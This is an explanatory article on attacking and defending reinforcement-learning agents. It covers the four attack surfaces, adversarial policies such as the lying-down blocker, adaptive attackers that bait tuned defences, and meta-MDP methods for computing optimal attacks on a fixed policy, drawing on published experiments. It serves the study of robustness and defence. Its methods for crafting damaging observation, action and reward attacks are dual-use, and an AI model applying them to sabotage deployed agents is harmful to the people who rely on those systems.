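# Defending reinforcement-learning agents against attackers who adapt to the defence

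## What does it mean to attack and to defend a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings, called the environment, change in response, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. The cycle then repeats. Engineers have applied the method to robots, board games, driving, trading and choosing advertisements for web pages. Attacking an agent means deliberately interfering with this cycle, usually to reduce the agent's reward but sometimes to make it behave in a way the attacker prefers. Defending an agent means choosing its behaviour so that interference does as little harm as possible.

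Research on attacks against neural-network agents grew quickly after *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), in which Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents that played four Atari games from the screen image. They computed small changes to the image that would disrupt the agent's choice of move. In one case, the best change effectively added a "fake" ball below the real one. Other researchers have since tampered with rewards, the environment and training itself. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a benchmark for testing such attacks, cites these studies as evidence that weaknesses can arise anywhere in the pipeline.

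### States, rewards and policies

A small example from *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces most of the vocabulary. An agent moves on a ten-by-ten grid in which some cells contain lava. The state is the cell where the agent stands, and the agent's actions are to move left, right, up or down, or to stay put. It starts in the top-left corner and should reach the bottom-right one, where it earns a reward of 1 on arrival and 1 more for each further step it stays. Stepping into lava gives a reward of −20. The run ends after 20 steps.

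This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a rule for the rewards, and a starting point. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. This holds in the grid, since how an agent got to its current cell doesn't affect which cell it reaches by stepping right.

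A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. For the grid, the policy can be a table with one entry per cell. For an Atari agent, it is a neural network that maps an image to a probability for each move. Researchers write the policy as $\pi$ and judge it by its value, which is the expected total reward. The shortest route through the grid takes 18 moves, so an agent following the best policy collects reward on moves 18, 19 and 20, and the policy's value is 3.

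Many tasks have no fixed end, and there a plain sum could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance in both the environment and the policy. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ maximises only the immediate reward. Harm is discounted in the same way, so a loss that an attacker causes early reduces the victim's value more than an equal loss later.

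An agent often does not know exactly which state it is in. A robot in a maze sees only what lies ahead, and, as Murphy points out, a picture of a door may fit many different places that call for different actions. The model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. The ordinary Markov decision process is the special case where the observation reveals the state. Under partial observation a good policy generally needs memory, because the route travelled so far helps the agent tell one door from another. An attacker who falsifies observations can make the state partially observable even in a task where the agent would normally see all of it.

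### One time step, four openings

McMahan and colleagues split each step of the cycle into the four moments when something passes between the agent and the environment. At each moment, an attacker can replace the true item with another. They call these moments attack surfaces and the agent under attack the victim.

1. The environment enters a state. In a state attack the attacker changes the state itself, as when someone picks up a robot vacuum cleaner in the hall and sets it down in the kitchen. What the machine then sees, what its next action earns and where it goes afterwards all follow from the new position.
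2. The victim receives an observation. An observation attack leaves the facts alone and falsifies the victim's view of them. Stickers on a road sign are the stock example: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describe black and white stickers that defeated a road-sign classifier. The sign means what it always meant. The harm comes through the action that a car takes after misreading it.
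3. The environment receives the victim's action. In an action attack it receives a different one. A driving program orders hard braking, say, and tampered electronics pass on a light touch of the pedal. The reward and the next state depend on the braking that actually happens.
4. The victim receives its reward. A reward attack falsifies the figure. A system that picks web advertisements may treat each click as a reward, and a competitor can run a script that clicks on the worthless ones.

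An attacker may control one or more of these surfaces. Reward attacks are unusual in that, against a trained policy that reads only the current observation, they change the total reward the agent receives but not its behaviour. While the agent is still learning, however, tampering with the reward can teach it the wrong behaviour.

The literature does not use these names consistently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), groups falsified observations with real changes to the environment as attacks on the "state space", and adds a separate class for attacks on the network's own parameters. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses "state perturbation" for noise added to observations. McMahan and colleagues use the terms more exactly, reserving "state attack" for changes to the environment itself and "observation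 attack" for changes only to what the agent observes.

Attacks on a learning agent differ from attacks on an image classifier because one error can affect the agent's later decisions. The agent acts on its mistake, ends up in a state it would not otherwise have reached, and has to decide again from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the disturbances as compounding along the agent's path. One wrong step next to lava can do more harm than a dozen in open ground, so an attacker has reason to choose when to interfere.

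### The opponent who plays badly on purpose

Some attackers cannot directly manipulate any of the four surfaces but can still do damage because they share the environment with the victim. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera sees by walking around, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, which then appear in a rival program's data feed, but cannot edit anyone else's orders.

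To find out how much harm such an attacker could do, the researchers simulated contests between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze a well-trained runner and trained a new blocker purely to beat it. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and it won 86% of the episodes, against 47% for a normal blocker. An opponent like this, which uses legal moves to make the victim fail, is called an adversarial policy.

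To test whether the blocker won just by getting in the way, the researchers fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. With this change, the runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker, although it did worse than before against normal opponents. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, without falsifying any of them.

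In these contests, as in the time step above, the victim had finished learning, but other attacks happen earlier. Vassilev and colleagues separate the training stage, where an attacker can poison the data or plant a backdoor for later use, from the deployment stage, where the model is complete and the attacker can only manipulate its inputs. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions work in which altered rewards during training led an agent to adopt the policy the attacker wanted. The distinction matters for defence because an agent that learns from corrupted experience may have no sound policy to protect.

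### What the attacker may do

No defence can cope with an attacker who can do anything. If an attacker could replace every observation with any other, the victim could learn nothing reliable from its observations and would do best to ignore them. A theory of defence therefore has to limit the attacker. McMahan and colleagues do this with an allowed set, $\mathcal{B}$, which lists the replacements the attacker can make at each point in a time step. When the true state is $s$ and the true observation is $o$, the attacker may show the victim any observation in $\mathcal{B}(s,o)$. The list can depend on what has happened so far in the step, since a forged camera image usually has to resemble the real one. If the list of permitted actions contains only the action the victim chose, the attacker cannot change the action.

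In experiments with images or sensor readings, the allowed set is commonly a numerical bound, so that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. In the grid, the allowed set depends on location instead. Most cells are guarded, and the attacker can act only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and the bottom left. Within those regions, it may make any change to the surface it controls.

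McMahan and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it stays inside the allowed set $\mathcal{B}$. Their model includes no test for tampering. The defender assumes that manipulations outside $\mathcal{B}$ are physically impossible or would expose the attacker, and that everything inside it will go undetected. In the unwatched corners of the grid, an attacker could repeatedly drive the victim into lava, and the attack would still count as stealthy even though any onlooker would find it odd. The definition also doesn't settle whether an attack would escape a statistical test on the victim's experience. Wu and colleagues use "stealthy" closer to its everyday sense, for attacks that avoid conspicuous anomalies in the environment or in the agent's behaviour.

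So the allowed set is an assumption about the attacker, and people dispute it. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* objects that observation attacks assume an attacker who can intercept the victim's inputs before it acts, which is impractical in many real applications. The size of the set is also a difficulty. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that trains against overly strong attacks may face a task it cannot solve and learn nothing, while one that trains against weak attacks gains little robustness. McMahan and colleagues concede that even an optimal defence may be of no use against too powerful an attacker. They advise improving detection, which in their terms means shrinking $\mathcal{B}$. For example, a camera in an unwatched corner removes options from the attacker's list before any policy comes into play.

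### Who moves first

Within the same allowed set, attackers differ in how much account they take of the defence. A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence it will meet. For example, an image doctored to fool one Atari agent is a fixed attack when shown to another, and Huang and colleagues found that such images can also fool other agents trained for the same game. An adaptive attacker designs or trains its attack against the defence actually in use. Vassilev and colleagues place adaptive attacks among those where the attacker knows the system fully, including its protections. Full knowledge helps, but an attacker can adapt with less. The attackers of Gleave and colleagues never saw the inside of the victim's network, but they could train by playing against it as often as they liked and watching what it did.

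A fixed defence is a policy, together with any filters or alarms around it, that does not change during attacks. It may still choose actions at random or remember earlier events, but it follows the same rule throughout. Deployed systems are normally fixed in this way. Gleave and colleagues note that standard practice in safety-critical work is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This reasoning is sound, but freezing the model also gives an attacker an unchanging target.

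Deploying a fixed policy is like having to announce a strategy before the opponent moves. The attacker can then look for its best response, the attack that best serves its purpose against that particular policy. This changes what counts as a good policy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always throws rock beats an opponent who habitually throws scissors, but loses every round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. A player who chooses among the three at random, with equal chances, loses nothing by being found out, because every reply does equally well on average.

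In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower replies. McMahan and colleagues argue that this is the natural model for defence. The leader's one advantage in moving first is that it can work out the follower's reply to each candidate policy before committing, and judge each policy by the value left after that reply.

The victim must choose a policy knowing which attacks are allowed but not which one it will face. The attacker can study that policy and will choose the allowed attack that best serves its goal. The problem is to find the policy that keeps the highest value after the attacker's response, and to determine whether that policy can be computed.

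## Why does a defence built for one attack fail against the next?

A designer who knows of one attack will naturally look for the policy that does best against it. Write $V(\pi,\nu)$ for the value the victim collects when it follows policy $\pi$ and the attacker uses attack $\nu$, and call the known attack $\nu_0$. Tuning the defence to that attack means choosing

$$\pi_0 = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi,\nu_0).$$

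Once the victim is in service, a hostile attacker will pick the most damaging attack in the allowed set, so the victim's real exposure is the left-hand side of

$$\min_{\nu} V(\pi_0,\nu) \;\le\; V(\pi_0,\nu_0),$$

where the minimum runs over all allowed attacks. The score against the known attack is only a ceiling on this number and gives no floor under it. Tuning can even push the exposure down, because the search for $\pi_0$ will accept any loss under other attacks in return for a small gain under $\nu_0$.

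### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. Each entry is the value the victim collects.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Defence 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the designer knows only attack 1 and chooses defence 1, which scores 9 in testing. The attacker studies it and switches to attack 2, which cuts the victim's value to 1. The designer responds with defence 2, the attacker returns to attack 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each new defence scores 9 against the attack it was built for, but the victim's value drops to 1 when the attacker switches. Defence 3 would end the cycle with the victim's value at 6, but a designer who tunes to one attack at a time never picks it, because another defence always scores 9 against the current attack.

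Choosing a defence at random helps the victim only a little, although random choice can avoid this kind of problem in rock, paper, scissors. A victim that tosses a coin between defences 1 and 2 gets 9 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 5 under either attack. Even this assumes that the attacker must choose its attack before it sees how the coin fell.

Training on both attacks at once is better. If each attack makes up half the training data, defences 1 and 2 average 5 and defence 3 averages 6, so the designer finds defence 3. But if attack 1 makes up 80% of the data, defence 1 averages 7.4 and wins again. Defence 3 has the highest average only when each attack's share is between three eighths and five eighths, and the designer can train on both attacks only if both are already known.

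Nearly all proposed defences target one specific, known attack, according to McMahan and colleagues, so an attacker can design a new one against the finished policy. A victim that tries to keep up needs ever more complex policies, each built with all the known attacks in mind. McMahan and colleagues call this endless retuning a "cat-and-mouse game". In 2025, Wu and colleagues similarly found that most defences for neural-network agents are built for particular types of attack, and that a common approach is adversarial training, in which the victim learns from experience that contains known attacks.

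### Bait

So far the attacker has shown its method honestly, but it has no reason to. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker could lie about its algorithm to lure the victim into a policy that benefits the attacker. In the table, suppose the victim starts with defence 3. The attacker uses attack 1 openly until the designer notices that defence 1 would earn 9 instead of 6, and installs it. Then the attacker switches to attack 2, and the victim gets 1. The attacker loses nothing by using attack 1 first, because defence 3 earns 6 under either attack.

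Game theorists have studied a related trick in security games, where a defender commits to a plan, such as a schedule of patrols, and an attacker then picks a target. The defender often doesn't know what the attacker values, so researchers proposed algorithms that learn it from the attacker's choices. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can defeat these algorithms by choosing as if it had other preferences. The defender then normally ends up with her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, which she could have worked out without observing the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proved for several models of the learning process that the attacker can always compute false preferences that serve it as well as possible, or nearly so. According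 to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the attacker's best lie in a security game, under mild assumptions, is always to pretend to want the exact opposite of what the defender wants, though this isn't true of two-player games in general.

The defenders in these security games lose fairly little. They already plan for the attacker's best reply, and the lie misleads them only about the attacker's aims, so they lose what they hoped to gain by learning but keep their worst-case value. But a victim that tunes itself to an observed attack hasn't planned for a reply. In the table, it ends up with 1, while a designer who ignored the bait would have kept 6.

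A defender can still use what it observes. Gan and colleagues had the defender commit beforehand to a rule for using what it learned, and in their experiments it did significantly better than a defender that overlooked the manipulation. Poker researchers have a similar idea called "safe opponent exploitation", in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing what it could secure against a perfect opponent. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that these methods normally start from an exact equilibrium strategy, but for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold 'em, programs have only approximations. Their version accepts a lower guarantee, which is the worst-case result of the player's approximate strategy.

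### The first tests on Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, a cheap technique from image classification. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a brighter or a darker value would push the network away from its preferred move, and shifts the pixel that way by a fixed amount $\epsilon$:

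$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image $x$, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the network's weighting of the possible moves, and $J$ is a loss that grows as this weighting shifts away from the highest-ranked move. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. The change is so small that it disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. Rounding every frame to 8 bits would therefore look like a perfect defence against this attack, but an attacker could probably get past it by raising $\epsilon$.

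Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, retrained an agent that had mastered Pong while adding either random noise or fast-gradient changes to every frame. They then stopped its learning and attacked it again. With enough of either in the retraining, the agent withstood fast-gradient changes, including some much larger or smaller than any it had trained on.

That is a real gain, but only against other strengths of the same attack. Kos and Song conceded that the agent might still be vulnerable to attacks that search for the best change by optimisation instead of taking a single step, but argued that such attacks are often too slow to use while an agent is playing. They had also built an attack that altered only the frames where the agent estimated that its prospects were high. It changed about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than changing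 every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode. They did not report testing the retrained agents against this better-timed attack.

The argument from speed is weaker than it was, because attackers now train a network beforehand to produce or guide the changes, so much of the slow work is done before the victim starts to play. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each defence in each environment against 2,328 trained attackers, and cites earlier studies that used 30, 50 or 216.

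### A retrained runner and a new blocker

Unlike Kos and Song, Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim and then built a new attack against the retrained version. The victim was the humanoid runner that kept losing to a blocker lying on the ground.

They retrained one copy of the runner against only the adversarial blocker, and another against either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random for each episode. The adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% (86% elsewhere in the paper) to about 10% against both copies. The copy trained only against the adversarial blocker lost its skill against a normal one. The other copy kept most of that skill, but the normal blocker now beat it in 57% of episodes, up from 48%.

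Gleave and colleagues then froze both copies and trained a new blocker against each. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first blocker had made it fall without touching it.

The new blockers also beat the original runner, so the weakness to tripping existed before retraining. The first blocker presumably never exploited it because it had an easier way to win. Testing against one attacker reveals one weakness, and the others stay hidden until that one is fixed.

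The researchers found the change of method partly encouraging, because retraining seemed to have closed off attacks that confuse the runner and left the attacker with physical interference. They thought that repeating the process with a growing pool of opponents might protect against a wider range of attacks. Later experiments on Go programs tested this idea. But an attacker needs much less training than its victim. The victims in these games had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, while a new adversary took 20 million, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The evidence from retraining is also limited to one game, one original runner and one round of defence.

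### Later tests, including two failures against the same attack

Adaptive attackers still do more damage than fixed ones in newer systems. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), researchers trained attackers against already trained agents that defend simulated computer networks. These attackers all lowered the defenders' reward significantly more than two attackers with fixed behaviour did.

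Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used attackers with less direct influence on the victim. These attackers are bystanders, either units in StarCraft II battles or cars in a driving simulator, that take no part in the victim's task and can affect the victim only through their own movements and actions in the shared space. After training against victims whose policies were fixed, the bystanders cut the victim's win rate from 100% to 4% in a one-against-one battle and from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway.

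Peng and colleagues then retrained a team of victims against three bystanders whose behaviour stayed the same. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. They also report that the retraining did not converge, meaning that the victims' performance never settled. The paper's text and table name different maps for this experiment, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

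They also tried PATROL, a defence from 2023 that treats the contest as a two-player Stackelberg game. A victim using PATROL won 82% of its one-against-one battles under attack. It won only 38% after the researchers retrained the attackers and altered the "adversarial density", apparently the number of bystanders. Because both changed at once, adaptation may not account for the whole drop.

Retraining at least raised the victim's score under the original attack in those StarCraft battles. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a case in which it lowered the score. At chosen points in a card game, the attacker deletes a legal action, such as raising, before the victim decides. Kujur tested this on Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, against a victim trained by self-play (playing against a copy of itself). With all its options, the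 victim won 0.05 per hand. It lost 0.58 per hand when the removals began only after training, and 2.65 when it continued training under them. A new victim trained under the removals from scratch lost 2.71.

Against an unchanged opponent, the victim could keep its old policy and lose only 0.58, so the best policy under the removals can't do worse than that. Part of the loss beyond 0.58 probably arises because the opponent also keeps learning in self-play and can learn to exploit a player whose options are missing. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because in Kuhn poker, a still smaller game, Kujur froze the opponent and the victim still lost 0.84 per hand, compared with 0.98 when the opponent kept learning. Kuhn poker has only two actions, so removing one leaves the victim nothing to decide.

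### Three causes

The simplest cause is narrow training data, which gives the victim no practice against the new attack. Two papers on drone control suggest that good design can partly make up for this. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that its controller, trained on attacks against its sensors, also copes with attack types it has not met, though less well when an attack hits several sensors together. *ASGARD* (2026) trained an ARMOR controller and its own on tampering with a single control channel, then tested both on the three others. After training on pitch, the drone's forward and backward tilt, ARMOR finished 49% of its missions and crashed in 35%, while ASGARD finished 77% and crashed in 7%. After training on a channel called gain, ARMOR finished 31% and ASGARD about 74%.

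ASGARD's developers ran this comparison, and they tested ARMOR on attacks against actions, although ARMOR's published tests covered attacks against sensors. The result is still evidence that a defence trained on one attack can work against some others. However, the unseen attacks came from a fixed list, and an attacker that trained against ASGARD would be harder to defend against.

Gleave and colleagues also gave the runner opponents that moved at random or lay lifeless. These were just as strange to it but won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the runner's defeats either. It lost to strange behaviour that the attacker's training had selected because it worked. Random variety in the victim's training data may therefore leave out the behaviour that would defeat it. Random noise did help Kos and Song's Pong agent, but in Kujur's poker games, practice with randomly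 chosen removals didn't help against well-chosen ones. The victim lost 2.64 per hand, compared with 2.45 after standard training. Another method, which randomly drops actions during training, reduced the loss to 1.82, but the margins of error overlap.

The victim may instead have an underlying weakness that many attacks can exploit, so that retraining against one attack blocks that attack but leaves the weakness in place. The doctored Atari images that also fooled other agents suggest this, because separately trained agents are unlikely to share a weakness by chance. Huang and colleagues found that the images did the most harm to the agent they were made for, less to agents trained with the same algorithm from a different starting point, and least to agents trained with a different algorithm, though the damage was still significant in most games.

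Kos and Song checked the Pong agent for something similar by altering a single frame step by step in two directions and recording which move the network chose at each point. The chosen moves formed a patchwork, with tiny alterations changing the move. After retraining, the patchwork seemed, if anything, more broken up. One frame is weak evidence, but it suggests that the retrained agent resisted the known attack while still making the abrupt changes of decision that such attacks exploit.

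Removing a weakness of this kind can make an agent worse against normal opponents. Hiding the opponent's position protected the runner from the adversarial blocker, but a normal blocker then beat it 78% of the time instead of 47%. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the original runner relied on features of its opponent that help in normal play but that an adversary can easily manipulate.

More practice helps little if the designer has misjudged what the attacker can do. Peng and colleagues tested CAMP, a defence meant for attackers who tamper directly with the victim's inputs, against their bystander attackers, who do no tampering. With CAMP, the victim won 6% of its one-against-one battles, compared with 4% without a defence. At a simulated road intersection, CAMP raised the victim's success rate from 28% to 44%.

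Kujur makes a similar point about attacks on actions. Existing guarantees cover an attacker who alters the action after the victim has chosen it, but they don't directly cover one who removes the option beforehand. In Kuhn poker, an attacker trained to replace actions reduced the victim's payoff by 0.24 per hand, while one trained to remove them reduced it by 1.01. Defence 3 in the payoff table is the worst-case defence for attacks 1 and 2, but its value of 6 isn't guaranteed under an attack 3 whose column the designer left out.

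Some attacks also leave the victim nothing useful to learn. In one of Kujur's grid games, a victim tries to reach a goal while an opponent tries to intercept it. Deleting the move "up" everywhere made no difference, because the victim took another route. Deleting whichever move mattered most in each position lowered the victim's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case in which retraining cannot help, because even a policy perfectly adapted to the attack cannot solve the task.

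## How does an attacker find the best attack on a fixed defence?

Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the attacker's environment. For example, if a fixed driving program brakes with probability 0.98 when it observes a red light, an attacker can treat that probability just as it treats the chance that the road is icy. Only the attacker still has choices to make, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can look for its best response with the same kind of algorithm that trained the victim.

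McMahan and colleagues show how to find the best attack on a fixed defence when the attacker has access to any of the four attack surfaces. They call the attacker's problem a meta-MDP because it is a higher-level process built from the victim, the attacker and the true environment.

### Four decisions in one time step

In the meta-MDP, each of the victim's time steps becomes four sub-steps. At each sub-step, the attacker sees one more item and decides what to pass on.

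| Sub-step | What the attacker has seen | What it may pass on | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state $s$ | a state from $\mathcal{B}(s)$ | the environment produces an observation |
| 2 | $s$ and observation $o$ | an observation from $\mathcal{B}(s,o)$ | the victim chooses an action |
| 3 | $s$, $o$ and action $a$ | an action from $\mathcal{B}(s,o,a)$ | the environment produces a reward |
| 4 | $s$, $o$, $a$ and reward $r$ | a reward from $\mathcal{B}(s,o,a,r)$ | the victim receives it and the next state begins |

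The second column lists the states of the meta-MDP, and the third lists its actions, which are the attacker's options from the allowed set. Replacements carry forward, so after a state attack the $s$ in the later rows is the new state. Since an allowed set can contain only the true item, the same construction covers an attacker with one surface or all four. The victim's policy appears only in the second row, where it gives the probability $\pi(a \mid o^{\dagger})$ of each action after the attacker has shown the observation $o^{\dagger}$.

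The attacker has a reward of its own, $g$, and seeks the attack $\nu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} g(s_t,a_t,r_t)\right].$$

For an attacker who only wants to do damage, $g$ is the negative of the victim's reward, $g = -r$. Another attacker may want the victim to follow some target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$. Then $g$ is 1 when the victim's action matches the action given by $\pi^{\dagger}$, and 0 otherwise. The best attack for this goal need not reduce the victim's reward at all.

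The attacker receives its reward $g$ only at the fourth sub-step of each time step. Applying the discount $\gamma$ at every sub-step would discount rewards by $\gamma^4$ per time step instead of $\gamma$, so McMahan and colleagues use $\gamma^{1/4}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.974, and four such factors multiply to 0.9. The first reward arrives three sub-steps after the start, which multiplies every attack's total by $\gamma^{3/4}$ and so doesn't change which attack is best.

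Because the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, standard theory guarantees that some optimal attack is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always makes the same replacement in the same situation. The attacker doesn't need to randomise, because a fixed victim isn't trying to predict it. It also needs very little memory, because it can forget $s$, $o$, $a$ and $r$ as soon as the next time step begins.

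McMahan and colleagues also prove that an attacker can compute such an attack in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. This holds if there are finitely many possible rewards, or if the attacker can't falsify rewards and so doesn't need to track them. In the lava grid, 100 cells, 100 possible observations, five actions and three reward values give at most 210,100 meta-states, which a computer can handle easily. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can instead learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

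These results help less when the state is a screen image, because the number of possible images is astronomical. One extension covers linear environments, where the probability of each next state is the inner product of two vectors, one describing the present state and action and the other the next state. The difficulty then depends on the length of the vectors instead of the number of states. If the victim's policy has the same form, so does the meta-MDP, and its vectors are at most one entry longer than the environment's or the policy's, whichever are longer. The meta-MDP needs its four sub-steps to stay linear, because merging them would multiply the policy's probabilities by the environment's and make the result quadratic. Neural-network policies generally don't have this linear form, so attacks on them need other methods.

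### Why a patient attacker does more damage

Consider an invented example with two states. In the first, a false observation costs the victim 1 and ends the episode. If the attacker shows the truth, the victim loses nothing and moves to the second state, where a false observation costs it 10 and ends the episode. Write $W$ for the most the attacker can gain from each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$W(2)=\max(10,\,0)=10, \qquad W(1)=\max(1,\;0.9\times 10)=9.$$

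A greedy attacker, which compares only immediate gains, takes the 1. A planning attacker waits and gets 9, and would wait for any $\gamma$ above 0.1. A designer who tested this victim only with the greedy attacker would estimate the possible loss at 1 instead of 9.

Greedy attacks can also help the victim by accident. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that a common attack can miss the optimum. The following example illustrates the paper's construction with invented numbers. A victim chooses between two branches. One gives a certain reward of 5. The other leads to a second choice, between 10 and 0, where the victim picks the 10 with probability 0.8, so the branch is normally worth 8. Suppose the attacker can reduce that probability to 0.4, which makes the branch worth only 4. An attacker that always makes the victim's preferred action less likely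 will push it towards the certain 5 and away from the second choice, where the attack would do the most harm. The best attack encourages the victim to take the branch it already prefers, then interferes at the second choice.

Huang and colleagues used this kind of attack on Atari agents in 2017. Sun and colleagues sort the usual greedy attacks into four types, including those that aim for the worst action or for the largest change in behaviour, and construct cases where each can fall short of the best attack. Such attacks can still do great damage in practice, and they take little compute.

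### When the attacker can falsify only observations

A solution for this narrower case came earlier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied a victim that would normally see the true state, and an attacker who shows it another state from the allowed set $\mathcal{B}(s)$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the victim's value $\tilde V$ under the most damaging attack satisfies

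$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in\mathcal{B}(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

The victim chooses its action as if it were in the false state $\hat s$, but the reward $R$ and the probability $p$ of each next state $s'$ depend on the true state $s$. The minimum gives the false state that does the most damage in the long run. Starting from any guess for $\tilde V$, repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the correct values. In small problems, a designer can compute the victim's worst-case value exactly this way, without guessing which attack will come.

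In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's task as an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the attacker's action is the state it shows the agent. They give forbidden states a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never chooses to show them. The meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues covers this case and the other attack surfaces.

A toy example with three states and two actions shows how much harm such an attacker can do. The second action earns a reward of 1 in state 1, the first action earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and every other choice earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without an attack has a value of 100 from every state. Suppose the attacker can show the victim any state. It shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, and state 1 when the victim is in state 2 or 3. The victim then chooses the wrong action every time, so its value is 0.

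### Attackers that learn

For agents with many sensors or image inputs, nobody can list every state and every false observation. Researchers instead train a neural network as the attacker, with the victim's loss as its reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary (2021)* took this approach, and also alternated between training the attacker and the victim. Its attacker, SA-RL, worked well against simulated robots whose observations contained up to 111 numbers. But it has to produce a complete false observation at each step, which for an Atari agent means a whole image. When Sun and colleagues trained it on Atari games, it barely reduced the victims' scores. In Pong, the score fell from 21 to 20.

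Sun and colleagues split the attack into two parts. A learned "director" chooses how to shift the victim's action probabilities, and a separate program, the "actor", searches for the allowed false observation that shifts them furthest in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's problem is much smaller than choosing an image. They proved that an optimal director still gives an optimal attack, because a false observation can harm the victim only by changing its action probabilities, and at least one best attack always changes them as far as the allowed observations permit.

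The new attack brought the Pong agent's score down to −21, the lowest possible, by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes of the same size, the greedy attack of Huang and colleagues brought it down to −10. The difference was larger in Road Runner, where the greedy attack cut the score from about 46,000 to 17,000 and the new attack cut it to 0.

The same researchers then attacked two sets of robot controllers that earlier work had reported as robust. Zhang and colleagues had trained the first set to choose similar actions for all allowed versions of an observation. The second set was trained with both that method and alternating training. Both attackers in this table could change observations by the same amount.

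| Simulated robot | Defence | Reward with no attack | Under SA-RL | Under the attack of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | similar actions | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | with alternating training | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker | similar actions | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker | with alternating training | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | similar actions | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
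| HalfCheetah | with alternating training | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant | similar actions | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | with alternating training | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

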